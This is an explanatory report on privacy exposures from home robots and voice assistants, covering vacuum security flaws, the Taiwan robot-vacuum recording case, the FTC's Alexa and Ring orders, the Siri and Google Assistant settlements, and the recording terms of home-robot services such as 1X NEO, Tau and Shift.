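The researcher says he reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. SharkNinja acknowledged the report on 12 March, promised a fix by 10 July and missed the date. He says the company also played down the severity. He published the technique in July, and SharkNinja patched its servers on 20 July, 141 days after the first report. Owners didn't have to install anything. SharkNinja said it had "completely addressed" the flaw and gave the same statement to the review site Vacuum Wars (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026).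 DJI took about two weeks to fix its own flaw, counting from the date it says it found the problem.

### The husband in Taiwan

*Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) describes a case in Taiwan that involved no security flaw. In September 2023 a man found a used toothbrush at the holiday home he shared with his wife, and garage video showed a stranger driving her there. Three months later he opened their robot vacuum's app to speak to her and saw her with another man through the live camera. He recorded what he saw, including his wife naked.

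A man used a robot vacuum's recording to sue his wife and her lover for infringing his marital rights, and won NT$500,000 (about US$16,000). His wife then filed a criminal complaint. *「小王前脫光擁抱」被掃地機器人錄下 人妻反控老公偷拍勝訴* (沈, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Taoyuan District Court convicted him of recording another person's sexual images without cause and sentenced him to five months. He could still appeal.

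The Taiwanese man sentenced to five months in the robot vacuum case can pay NT$150,000 instead of serving the sentence, according to 魏's *掃地機器人抓姦，罰15萬貴嗎？* (2026). "Jailed" is therefore probably the wrong word, though the OECD's *Taiwan Man Jailed for Using Robot Vacuum's AI* (2026) and other English accounts use it. Fradella and colleagues report a fine of about US$4,700 on top of the five months, but NT$150,000 is worth roughly that much, so the English reports seem to have counted one penalty twice.

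The husband reasonably argued in his defence that the recording was not "without cause". His wife had bought the vacuum, so he hadn't installed a hidden camera. The vacuum was in the living room, not a bedroom or bathroom, and it gave a spoken alert and showed a light when it started up and when it recorded. The civil courts had also accepted, at first instance and on appeal, that he needed the recording as evidence.

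The criminal court found that the husband had taken an extra step by recording, because the app let him see into the home without doing so and he pressed the record button only after he saw the stranger. It added that his wife might not have heard the alert, and that hearing it would not have meant agreeing to be recorded naked. It also held that people who gather evidence to protect their rights must use proportionate means, according to 三立新聞網's *妻脫光光見小王！「掃地機器人」變目擊者 尪獲賠50萬「1舉動」遭判刑* (2026). A divorce lawyer told 魏 that the two outcomes don't conflict, because a civil court decides whether it can use the evidence and a criminal court decides whether to punish someone for how they got it.

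Fradella and colleagues find both rulings defensible but think that the law on evidence from household devices is a patchwork. The criminal ruling at least gives some protection to a person whose spouse controls the app. It also undercuts the common assumption that people who could have noticed a warning light or spoken alert have accepted the recording. But the court punished the husband for recording, and it's less clear what it would have done if he had only watched.

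魏 also describes a man who twice hid a camera in a bathroom to catch his wife on the phone. The camera never recorded anything, but a court sentenced him to four months for the attempt. The man with the vacuum succeeded and got only one month more. Recording was also much easier for him because the camera was already in the home and connected to his phone.

### The cases side by side

| How the data got out | Case | People or devices exposed | Confirmed harm |
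|---|---|---|---|
| The company's terms allowed it | None of the five | | |
| Contractors misused their access | iRobot, 2020 | People in some of at least 15 images | Strangers saw and shared intimate pictures, including one of a child |
| Security flaw | Ecovacs, 2024 | An unknown number of hijacked vacuums | Hackers shouted slurs and chased pets |
| Security flaw | DJI Romo, 2026 | About 6,700 vacuums counted in nine minutes | None established; DJI could not rule out a handful of cases |
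| Security flaw | Shark, 2026 | About 674,000 vacuums replied to a probe | None known |
| A member of the household used the robot | Taiwan, 2023 | The wife and her lover | The husband recorded his wife naked and used the video in court |

The cases with the largest number of exposed devices have the least confirmed harm, partly because the columns measure different things. The researchers who found the DJI and Shark flaws counted machines that an attacker might have reached, and they were not trying to spy on anyone. In the iRobot and Taiwanese cases, someone had seen the pictures before the public heard about them.

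The first row is empty because collection that follows the terms is rarely treated as an incident. If a company uses a family's recordings as its privacy notice permits, there is no break-in to report and perhaps nobody who knows enough to complain. Even in the iRobot case, the images had reached the annotators through iRobot's normal process before anything went wrong. A list of incidents therefore tends to overstate hackers' share of the problem and understate that of companies' ordinary practices.

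### Only discovered incidents appear

Most intrusions would not come to light the way these cases did. Somebody passed the iRobot screenshots to journalists. The Ecovacs hijackers revealed themselves by shouting. Azdoufal posted about his discovery as he made it, and the Taiwanese husband gave his recording to a court. A hacker who quietly watched through a vacuum for an hour and then disconnected would probably leave nothing for the household to notice.

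Press reports can give a badly distorted idea of how common noisy and silent intrusions are, because households are more likely to notice the noisy ones. Suppose there were 100 of each, and households noticed 90 of the noisy intrusions but only one of the silent ones. If the press reported every intrusion that households noticed, noisy intrusions would seem 90 times as common as silent ones, even though the true numbers were equal. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the reported counts can't be corrected.

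Incidents can also take years to become public. The annotators posted the iRobot images in 2020, but the public didn't learn of them until December 2022. A count made in 2026 will miss any incidents from that year that become public in 2028.

Incident databases have the same gaps because they depend heavily on news reports. *Incident 521*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the iRobot images, is based on a single article. The OECD's monitor collects and classifies news stories automatically, and its labels can be odd. It classifies the ABC's demonstration as an actual harm to the family, which had consented to it, but classifies another report on the same weaknesses as only a hazard. It also lists the Taiwanese case as a misuse of AI, although the husband didn't need the vacuum's AI to use the camera or the record button.

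The bias can also exaggerate harm. News outlets favour alarming stories, so readers may mistake a flaw that exposed thousands of vacuums for thousands of break-ins. A brand that attracts more researchers will also have more published flaws, even if its products are safer than an unexamined competitor's. The five cases prove that data can leave the home by each of these routes, but they can't show how often intrusions happen or which brand is safest. Even in its statement about a "handful of potential exceptions", DJI didn't say what happened in them or whether it had told the owners.

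## Voice assistant recordings and the cases they led to

Voice assistants have led to several large court cases in the United States, even though many have no camera. The court files contain internal details that reports of leaks usually lack, such as how many employees could open customers' recordings and what a company kept after a customer pressed "delete".

### How a speaker records by mistake

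A smart speaker has to listen constantly for its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", without sending everything it hears to the company. A small model on the device scores each short stretch of sound for how closely it resembles the wake word. If the score is above a set threshold, the device starts sending audio to the company's servers, where larger models interpret the request. Otherwise, the device soon overwrites the sound. Alexa then makes both an audio file and a text file of each request it sends, according to the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), which the Justice Department filed on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

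If the threshold is too high, the speaker fails to respond to people calling it, and if it is too low, it responds to a similar name or a line on television. A larger model on the server can check for the wake word again, but by then the audio has left the home. Lawyers in the Google Assistant case call a mistaken activation a "false accept", which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2026) defines as a device sending audio to Google because it detected a wake phrase that nobody had spoken.

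Even a low error rate produces many accidental recordings when millions of speakers are in use. Amazon had sold well over 100 million Echo speakers by 2023. If 100 million speakers each made one accidental recording a month (a made-up rate), Amazon would receive more than three million a day.

Accidental recordings are valuable for training. To teach a model not to mistake "Alexis" for "Alexa", engineers need examples of sounds that fooled it, and often a person has to confirm that nobody said the wake word. Reviewers therefore have reason to listen to recordings that people never meant to make. The plaintiffs in the Google case alleged that the company used such recordings to improve speech recognition. They also alleged that its devices could start recording after "alarm events" such as the sound of breaking glass, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins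 final court approval*.

### The disclosures of 2019

Many customers first learned in 2019 that people listened to some of these recordings. Bloomberg reported that thousands of Amazon workers reviewed Alexa clips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023). In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor and found 153 that the device should not have made. The share of accidental recordings overall may differ from that 15%, since reviewers may receive an unusual share of difficult clips. Google said its reviewers heard about 0.2% of all recordings. Later that month a contractor told The Guardian that people who graded Siri's responses regularly heard medical conversations and couples having sex. Apple said they heard less than 1% of daily activations.

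All three companies changed their practices within months. Amazon added a setting that let customers opt out of human review. Google paused its reviews and then asked users to opt in again. Apple suspended its programme and apologised. It then stopped keeping recordings by default and let only its own employees listen to recordings from customers who opted in. Amazon's change was the weakest because it protected only customers who found the setting.

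### What the FTC alleged about Alexa

The US government sued Amazon on 31 May 2023 and filed a proposed settlement the same day, so no court tested the allegations. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon kept their recordings indefinitely by default, even if a child had stopped using the device years earlier. Amazon told the FTC that it kept them to respond to children's commands, let parents review old recordings, and improve speech recognition. The FTC replied that answering a command takes only a few seconds and that the other two purposes don't require keeping a recording forever. It also pointed out that children speak differently from adults, which made the recordings a "valuable data bank" for training Alexa.

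Until mid-2019, Amazon deleted only the audio when a customer deleted a recording. It kept the written transcript and could still use it to improve its products. The transcript disappeared from the customer's screen along with the "play" button, so the customer had good reason to think it had been deleted too.

Amazon also kept some location data from the Alexa phone app after customers had asked it to delete the data. The company found the problem in February 2018 and recorded it as fixed that October, but discovered in April 2019 that it wasn't. It took corrective action in September 2019 but found more deletion errors that month and on four later occasions, the last in early 2022. Amazon seems more likely to have lost track of its copies than to have planned to deceive customers.

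The best-known allegation is that 30,000 employees had access to Alexa recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them had no business need for it. This figure covers everyone who could have listened, whether or not they did. Bloomberg's "thousands" refers to workers who reviewed recordings as part of their job, so the two figures don't conflict.

### What Amazon had to delete

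Judge Tana Lin signed the settlement on 19 July 2023. Amazon paid a civil penalty of $25 million, which is about 35 minutes of revenue at the $380 billion a year given in the complaint. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) required three kinds of deletion:

1. Amazon had six months to set up a process for finding child profiles that nobody had used for at least 18 months. It must delete a child's personal information within 90 days of finding such a profile, unless the parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again.
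2. When customers ask Amazon to delete voice recordings or app location data, it must delete all of the data concerned, including full transcripts.
3. When parents ask Amazon to delete what Alexa has collected from their child, it must delete all of the child's personal information.

The order bars Amazon from using deleted information to build or improve a model, but expressly allows it to keep using any model it built before the deletion. Amazon could therefore keep using a speech model trained on a child's voice in 2018 after deleting every recording of that child. SafeWise's *What Amazon’s FTC Settlement Means if You Love Ring and Alexa* wrongly told readers that Amazon would have to stop using products designed with data from children's Alexa accounts.

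The order has other gaps. It doesn't stop Amazon from keeping adults' recordings indefinitely by default. Its definition of voice information excludes recordings that Amazon can't reasonably link to any other personal information, so the company can keep a clip if it has cut the link to the customer. The 20-year privacy programme it requires, which includes limits on employees' access, covers only location data. For voice recordings, which the 30,000 figure refers to, the order forbids Amazon to mislead customers about who has access but doesn't limit how many employees may have it.

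### The Ring case

The FTC sued Ring, a maker of home security cameras and video doorbells, on the same day. Some of the worst conduct in the case happened before Amazon bought Ring in February 2018. Ring's products are not voice assistants, but the case is perhaps the closest US precedent for cameras on home robots, because customers put the cameras in bedrooms and Ring used the videos to train software.

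According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch every customer's videos before September 2017. That summer, one employee watched thousands of videos from the cameras of at least 81 women, looking for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, her supervisor first told her that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts, and didn't take the report further until noticing that the man watched only "pretty girls". Ring's own systems had not detected his misuse. The FTC concluded that Ring "has no idea" how many times its staff had misused their access.

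Some employees and contractors had a legitimate task, such as labelling people and objects in the videos to train algorithms. Until December 2017, Ring's terms mentioned using recordings to improve products but didn't tell customers that staff could review all of them. The iRobot testers' agreements also left this out. In early 2018 (the complaint gives both January and February), Ring limited this work to public videos and those of employees, contractors, friends and relatives who had agreed in writing.

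Outsiders also got into Ring accounts, mostly by trying passwords that had leaked from other websites or were easy to guess. Between January 2019 and March 2020 they compromised about 55,000 US customers' accounts. In at least 910 of these, the intruder did something more invasive, such as watching a video or viewing the customer's profile. In at least 20 cases the access lasted more than a month. Some intruders used the cameras' speakers to threaten people, and one child became so afraid of her bedroom that she needed therapy. In May 2019 Ring began offering optional two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password, but fewer than 2% of customers turned it on that year.

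Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, according to CBS News' *Amazon's Ring gave employees "unfettered" access to customer videos, FTC alleges*. Unlike the Alexa order, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) in the Ring case also covered models.

| | Alexa order | Ring order |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings to delete | Those of children with long-unused profiles, and those that users or parents ask Amazon to delete | Customer videos from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed and annotated, within 30 days |
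| Other data to delete | App location data, on request | Numerical descriptions of faces collected before March 2018, within 90 days |
| Models | Amazon may keep those it built before deleting the data | Ring must delete those developed from the annotated videos, within 90 days, unless this is technically infeasible |
| Staff access to recordings | No limit on numbers | No human review except in five situations, including legal process and customer consent |

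The FTC announced that Ring would have to delete "data, models, and algorithms derived from videos it unlawfully reviewed". The order is narrower, covering only models that Ring can reasonably identify as developed from the annotated videos. Ring can also keep a model if its chief executive swears that deleting it is infeasible and explains why. That statement goes to the FTC, and the order's deletion terms don't require Ring to publish it, so the order doesn't prove that Ring destroyed any model.

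Under the consent rule, Ring's staff can watch a customer's video for research only if the customer has specifically agreed, and accepting the general terms of use doesn't count. Only the account holder or someone they have authorised can give this consent, so a babysitter who appears in the video has no say.

### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle *Lopez v. Apple*, a class action over accidental Siri recordings. The plaintiffs also alleged that Apple shared recordings with third parties for quality checks and that the recordings might have led to targeted advertisements, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple's Siri Payments Begin After Claims the Assistant Recorded Personal Moments*. The judge gave final approval on 16 October 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey, one of the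 plaintiffs' law firms. Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* dates the approval to 14 October and adds that an appeal filed in November ended on the 25th of that month.

Apple's settlement payments began to reach claimants on 23 January 2026, TechRepublic's *$95M Payout* reports. Claimants had been told to expect up to $20 a device for as many as five devices. iDrop News' *Apple’s $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving* reports that they received about $8.02 a device, or $40.10 at most, and puts the total payout at about two thirds of the $95 million. At that rate, the payout covered roughly 8 million devices.

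Google's $68 million settlement is at an earlier stage. Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave final approval on 13 October 2026 and overruled seven objections, but the money can't be paid out until she enters a judgment and any appeals are over. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Rijo reports that the lawyers will get about $22.7 million plus $1 million in costs, while people who bought Google's devices will get about $18 to $56 each and people with privacy claims will get about $2 to $10 each.

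These amounts reflect the strength of the legal claims more than the seriousness of the intrusion. A claimant gets four points for each Google device bought, up to three devices, but one point for being recorded by accident or having a recording sent to an outside reviewer. In 2022 the judge let buyers sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition. She refused to let people sue as a group over accidental recordings or human review, so those claimants would have had a harder time at trial.

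A speaker records people other than its owner, and Google's settlement covers everyone who shares a home with a Google Assistant user, including children, whose parents can claim for them. It excludes visitors and people who work in the home unless their own Google accounts are linked to a device with the assistant.

Neither Apple nor Google admitted wrongdoing, and the court's notice to Google customers states that the settlement doesn't mean the company broke any law. Nobody has proved at trial how often the assistants recorded by mistake, or that the recordings led to advertisements. The number of claims is not a reliable measure of accidental recordings, because claimants had a financial reason to report them.

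The amounts aren't good evidence of guilt either. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that Apple could owe roughly $1.5 billion if it lost at trial, according to Fortune (2025). Apple settled for $95 million, about 6% of that. A company that saw only a 6% chance of losing $1.5 billion would roughly break even by settling for that amount, and would also save the cost of a trial. A company with a much weaker defence would also have been glad to accept those terms.

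### The private lawsuits over Alexa

Amazon has continued to fight lawsuits over Alexa recordings. In July 2025 a federal judge in Washington State let registered Alexa users sue as a group under the state's consumer protection law, but refused to let people who had never registered a device seek damages as a group under wiretap laws. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) explains that the second group had no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person. This is a serious obstacle for any bystander, because Amazon holds the recordings and a visitor can hardly know how often someone else's speaker was activated by mistake.

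Amazon asked an appeals court to review the decision, arguing in part that the group might include people with no right to sue. It said a false activation could "in theory" record something, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025).

In spring 2026 Judge Robert Lasnik rejected most of the case. He held that Amazon had "clearly and repeatedly disclosed" that it kept Alexa data and used it to improve its services, as Top Class Actions (2026) reports. He accepted that the company's promises about deletion could have misled people, especially if it kept transcripts, and that its disclosures about accidental recordings may also have misled them for a time. But he found no evidence that would allow a reasonable jury to conclude that this had harmed the plaintiffs. Some unregistered users could still pursue wiretap claims individually,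 according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. On 15 April 2026 the registered users asked Lasnik to reinstate their claims, saying he had ignored competing evidence.

These customers won no money over the transcripts at the centre of the FTC's case. The FTC can act against a misleading promise that is likely to injure or deceive consumers, but these plaintiffs had to show what the promise had cost them, which few people can do for a transcript they didn't know existed.

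A separate case in Illinois avoids much of this problem because the state's biometric privacy law lets people recover $1,000 for a negligent violation without proving any further harm. In November 2025 a federal judge allowed a group lawsuit on behalf of Illinois residents for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014. A voiceprint is a numerical description of a voice that can identify the speaker. The ruling, which is sealed but described in Bloomberg Law's *Alexa Users Win Class Status in Amazon Biometric Privacy Suit* (2025), doesn't decide whether Amazon broke the law. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) puts the group at 1.2 million people. If each person were awarded $1,000, Amazon could owe $1.2 billion, far more than Apple's and Google's settlements combined.

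### Amazon ends local voice processing

In March 2025 Amazon told some Echo owners that it would remove the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting on 28 March. With the setting on, the speaker converted speech to text itself and sent Amazon the text but not the audio. The setting was available only in the United States, in English, on three Echo models. Amazon said it was removing the setting because Alexa's new generative AI features depend on the processing power of its cloud.

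This is a plausible reason for the new features, since a cheap speaker can't run a large language model. It is less convincing for timers, which these speakers could already set without sending any audio. Maintaining two systems costs money, though, and Amazon said very few customers used the setting.

Customers can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but then Alexa can't recognise individual voices. They also have to trust Amazon to delete the audio after processing it, whereas with the on-device processing setting the audio never reached Amazon. The FTC's complaint describes years in which Amazon's deletions were incomplete.

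### Police access and the Arkansas Echo

In November 2015, Victor Collins was found dead in a hot tub at the home of James Bates in Bentonville, Arkansas. Police charged Bates with murder and obtained a warrant for anything his Amazon Echo speaker had recorded around the time of the death. Amazon gave them account details but resisted handing over the recordings. It argued that free speech protections cover both requests to Alexa and Alexa's answers, so police should have to show a stronger need for them than usual.

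Bates agreed in March 2017 to release the recordings, and Amazon handed them over, so no court decided whether Amazon was right. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge that November, saying that the evidence supported more than one reasonable explanation.

An Echo that works as intended would have recorded only requests that followed the wake word, so police would usually need a false activation to hear an argument or a struggle. They would also need the company to have kept the recording. Under Alexa's default settings at the time of the FTC's complaint, a request to Amazon could have reached back years. Bates's consent was enough to release everything the Echo had sent to Amazon, including anything it had picked up from his guests that night.

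## Companies that record homes to train robots

Journalists and regulators uncovered much of what Amazon, Ring and iRobot did with recordings from homes. Some robot companies now say openly that they want such recordings. Ecovacs invites owners of its vacuums to join a programme that uses their photos and audio. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, sells a household humanoid called NEO and wants to train it on what it records in customers' homes. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends humanoids to clean homes for $30 an hour and films every visit. Shift cleans apartments in New York for free, using human cleaners who wear cameras.

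These recordings are hard to get any other way. Language models learned from the huge amount of text on the web, but the web has no comparable supply of recordings of robots doing housework, according to Pebblebed's *Tau Robotics*, a profile of the start-up by one of its investors. Existing collections often cover only one setting, one set of objects or a small range of tasks.

### Ecovacs's product improvement programme

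Ecovacs first gathered training data with outside institutions around the world. After its vacuums went on sale, it also used data from owners who had opted into its "Product Improvement Program", according to a company statement quoted by Schneier in *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*. The vacuums still work for owners who do not opt in.

Ecovacs said that its users were "willingly participating", but at best that is true of the person who has the app. The vacuum may also record a flatmate or a visiting child who has not been asked.

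The company's spokesperson said that the vacuum anonymises the data before uploading it and that Ecovacs strictly controls who can view and use it afterwards. The anonymisation presumably includes the blurring of human shapes. CHOICE reports that Ecovacs's privacy policy describes the blurring as an effort to "eliminate the possibility" of identifying a person. Blurring is unlikely to achieve that, because the address label on a parcel can identify a household when nobody is in the picture, and blurring doesn't disguise a recorded voice. Ecovacs didn't respond when CHOICE asked for comment.

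According to Australian coverage in 2024, Ecovacs's policy allowed it to keep and use voice recordings, videos and photos that an owner had deleted in the app. This resembles Amazon's old practice of keeping Alexa transcripts, except that Ecovacs disclosed it. The reason may be technical, because if the vacuum really removes everything that links a photo to its owner, Ecovacs can't later find that owner's photos to delete them. But in that case nobody can fully withdraw from the programme, and owners ought to know this before they join.

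Schneier's page also links to a 2020 article in which Ecovacs described running its trained recognition model offline, inside the vacuum, to protect privacy. This on-device processing can keep ordinary pictures at home, but Ecovacs still needs pictures to train the next version of the model.

### What 1X has promised NEO's owners

NEO is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, and 1X advertises it for chores such as folding laundry and loading the dishwasher (Sandoval, 2026, *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy*). It costs $20,000, or $499 a month for subscribers, whose robots ship later. When 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025, it planned to deliver the first robots in 2026, mainly in the United States.

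It is unclear whether any paying customer had a NEO at home by early December 2026. In July, Mielnik (2026) still expected the robot to reach American homes at the end of the year (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра (2026) ran a headline saying that humanoids had finally come to apartments. It described NEO as already on sale and controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset, but being on sale does not mean that any had been delivered. In November, 1X was also promoting a NEO head without a body, which would sit on a mantelpiece and control smart-home devices, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*.

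The evidence on NEO is therefore mostly about what 1X has promised. For complicated chores, a 1X employee takes control and sees through the robot's cameras, as Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, explains. According to the company, owners can limit this in several ways:

- They schedule teleoperation in an app, and no operator can take control without their approval.
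- They can mark no-go zones, which NEO's software will keep it from entering.
- They can have people blurred so that the operator can't see them.
- They can opt out of having their data used to improve NEO.

TechSpot reports that rings around the robot's ears also change colour when an operator is in control. This should help the owner, but a guest would have to know what the colour means.

Refusing remote operators could make NEO much less useful. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, acknowledged that people would do most of the work remotely at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. A newspaper reporter who tried NEO before its launch watched it fetch water and load a dishwasher but never saw it do anything autonomously, according to TechSpot. The robot may have improved since, but an early owner who never allows remote control might have paid $20,000 for a machine that can't yet do much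 of the housework.

1X has described its use of training data in two different ways. Børnich said that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 does so "because you're okay with that social contract", and that 1X can't improve the product without customers' data, PC Gamer reports. In its FAQ, however, 1X tells customers that it doesn't sell data from real-world tasks or use it to profile them, and that "you can always opt out", according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. Both statements could be accurate if 1X collects the data by default and expects most early buyers to leave the setting alone. But opting out of training doesn't stop all recording, because NEO needs its cameras to move around and an operator needs them to see. The quoted opt-out sentence also leaves unclear whether 1X would remove recordings it had already used.

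The launch contracts don't resolve this. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), anyone who pays the deposit ($200, according to Mielnik) confirms that they have read and consented to the company's privacy policy. But 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 27 October, covers website visitors, orders and job applicants. It describes cookies in some detail but doesn't mention the robot's cameras, its operators or training. Its section on children concerns a website "not directed to children", whereas a robot in a family home would record them all the time. 1X presumably needs a different notice for the robot.

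Customers first see the full Terms of Sale when they buy. They can cancel and get their deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to order, so they should have time to read the terms without losing money. Under the pre-order terms, the entire agreement consists of those terms and the privacy policy, which suggests that a customer couldn't easily enforce the opt-out promise as part of it. A consumer protection agency might still treat a false promise on the website as deceptive.

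The policy allows some disclosures that would matter a great deal if 1X applied the same rules to NEO's recordings. The company may give personal information to the authorities or to private parties when it believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate to comply with the law or defend against claims. It may also sell or transfer the information as part of a merger or bankruptcy, so a promise not to sell recordings would be less reassuring if it didn't cover those transfers.

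In TechRadar, Kathleen McGee warns buyers to be "very clear about how the data is being used and shared". Judging by these documents, buyers who pre-ordered early could not have known that clearly. Børnich has been more candid about security and accepts that a breach is always possible, though 1X says it has several layers of protection.

### A cleaning visit by Tau

Tau's terms are much more specific than 1X's, perhaps because Tau already works in customers' homes. It launched its service in late July 2026 as a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026). It can still film only a small number of homes. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, told KTVU that the company had eight humanoids and used most of them for development (*Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*).

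**Booking.** Customers need an invitation, and in early December Tau was still limiting the service to selected applicants, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026). Bedrooms and bathrooms are off limits unless the customer opts in when booking, and the customer can exclude any other room, area or object. Tau advertises one of its robots, Chelsea, as particularly good at kitchens and bathrooms, so it presumably expects many customers to allow bathrooms.

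Tau's staff bring the robots by minivan, usually two per visit. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) explains that an adult has to stay at home the whole time and that Tau doesn't accept keys, lockboxes or door codes. This is less convenient than an ordinary cleaning service, but it means someone is there to see where the robots go.

An operator and AI together control each of Tau's cleaning robots, and the operator sees through the robot's cameras. The operators are trained and work off site, according to KTVU. Each robot has three cameras, one on its head and one on each wrist, which record continuously, so two robots produce six hours of video in a one-hour visit. Tau also logs depth and spatial data, joint positions, forces, and every command the operator sends. A control model learns from the resulting pairs of observations and actions.

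Tau says it has disabled the microphones and records no audio. The operator can talk to people in the home through a speaker but can't hear them. Tau doesn't blur faces, though it promises not to use facial recognition, build face templates or match faces across visits.

Tau gives the operator the list of excluded areas before the visit and relies on the operator to stay out of them. 1X says NEO's software will enforce no-go zones, which should be more reliable if the software works. With either method, a camera may still see into an excluded area through an open door.

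Anyone present can end the visit, including a flatmate who objects to the cameras. The customer then loses the $30 unless Tau chooses to refund it. The robots will already have recorded part of the home and perhaps the flatmate.

Live video from a home visit goes only to an operator station inside Tau's facility, but staff can open saved video remotely. Tau's engineers have access, as do supervisors and support staff if there is a complaint or a problem with operation or safety. Contractors help to store and process the data. Tau gives the company that labels its video view-only access. This is better than letting a contractor export the files, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the iRobot leak, because workers there posted screenshots.

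Tau keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. It also uses the video to make a service record of what the robots cleaned, how long it took and what went wrong, and keeps that record for seven years. Its terms give it a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free licence to the footage, and the licence continues even if the customer closes the account.

**Deletion.** If a customer asks Tau to delete the video, Tau promises not to use it again, but it can't "un-train" a model that has already learned from the footage (the next section covers this problem). A request made on the evening of the visit may come before any training, but one made a year later probably won't. Tau's website describes a robot called Elon that makes weekly visits in two neighbourhoods, which would produce about 50 recordings of a regular customer's home in a year.

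### Recording as the price of a cleaning

Tau doesn't sell unrecorded visits. "The video our robot records is not a byproduct of the cleaning", the company says on its website, and recording "is why the service is priced the way it is". Tau has no separate training copy with the faces removed.

The price looks too low to cover the labour. San Francisco's minimum wage is over $19 an hour, so two operators would cost at least $38 an hour in wages. If the $30 covers both robots, as it seems to, Tau loses money before paying for the minivan or the robots, which cost $50,000 each to make. A start-up may also set a low price to attract its first customers, so the gap between price and cost doesn't measure the video's value. According to The Gadgeteer, Gatsby, a competitor, reported completing a fully autonomous clean in San Francisco for $150. The Chinese company X Square Robot reportedly sends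 robots into homes alongside human cleaners for about $7.

The Gadgeteer advises anyone who objects to the filming not to book, because the footage is "the entire trade". Tau says on its website that learning from real work in real homes is the only way it knows to build robots that don't need an operator. That may be true of cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen, but it doesn't explain why Tau has to use unblurred faces or keep the video forever. Pebblebed's profile lists simulation among Tau's research methods, and Roborock says it trains obstacle recognition entirely on simulated homes. A company can also pay people to let it record their homes, as iRobot did, although the iRobot leak shows that paying people doesn't guarantee their privacy.

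Tau's promise not to sell customers' personal information matters because there are willing buyers. Robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Tau could still make money from the recordings in other ways, such as selling the services of a robot trained on them.

Tau tells customers plainly what it will do with the video, so they can weigh that against the price and decide whether they want the cleaning. Their guests, children and flatmates don't get that choice, even though Tau also trains its models on their faces.

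### Shift's free cleaning

Shift records homes using cameras worn by human cleaners as they work. Because people do the cleaning, Shift needs no remote operator. People can already clean almost any apartment, so Shift can also start collecting data without first building a capable robot. However, a worn camera doesn't record the motor commands a robot would need to make the same movements. Engineers have to work those out from the video or get them from other data.

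Calli Schroeder, who directs the AI and human rights programme at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, called Shift's offer "a diabolically creative way to sell privacy invasion" (EPIC, 2026). She thinks people greatly underestimate how much sensitive information home recordings capture. A cleaner has to move things and wipe behind them, so the camera is likely to get close to medicines, letters and family photographs.

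Schroeder also called the free cleaning "a pittance" compared with the profit a company might make from compiling and selling the data. This is hard to judge, because the profit is so far only potential, and a large collection could be very valuable even if one more apartment adds little to it. Shift's customers get more for their time than the iRobot tester who received $30 for three months of recording, since most people would pay more than that for a single cleaning. But customers would find it hard to keep children out of view of someone who is cleaning the whole apartment.

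Schroeder warned that the technology could eventually put cleaners out of work, so Shift's cleaners may be helping to train their replacements. Tau's operators are in much the same position.

### The terms side by side

A dash marks a point on which the statements cited here give no answer.

| | Ecovacs programme | 1X NEO | Tau | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The owner buys the vacuum | $20,000, or $499 a month | $30 for one hour | Free |
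| Sensors | Camera and microphone | Cameras | Three cameras on each robot, plus depth and movement data; no audio | Cameras worn by cleaners |
| Who watches live | No remote operator | A 1X employee, when the owner approves | One operator for each robot | — |
| Can the household refuse? | Yes, by not joining | The owner can opt out of training and decline operators | Only by not booking or by ending the visit | — |
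| Blurring | Human shapes that the vacuum detects | People, in the operator's view | None | — |
| Retention | Ecovacs may keep recordings after the owner deletes them in the app | No rule for robot recordings in the 2025 policy | Video indefinitely, unless the customer asks for deletion; service records for seven years | — |
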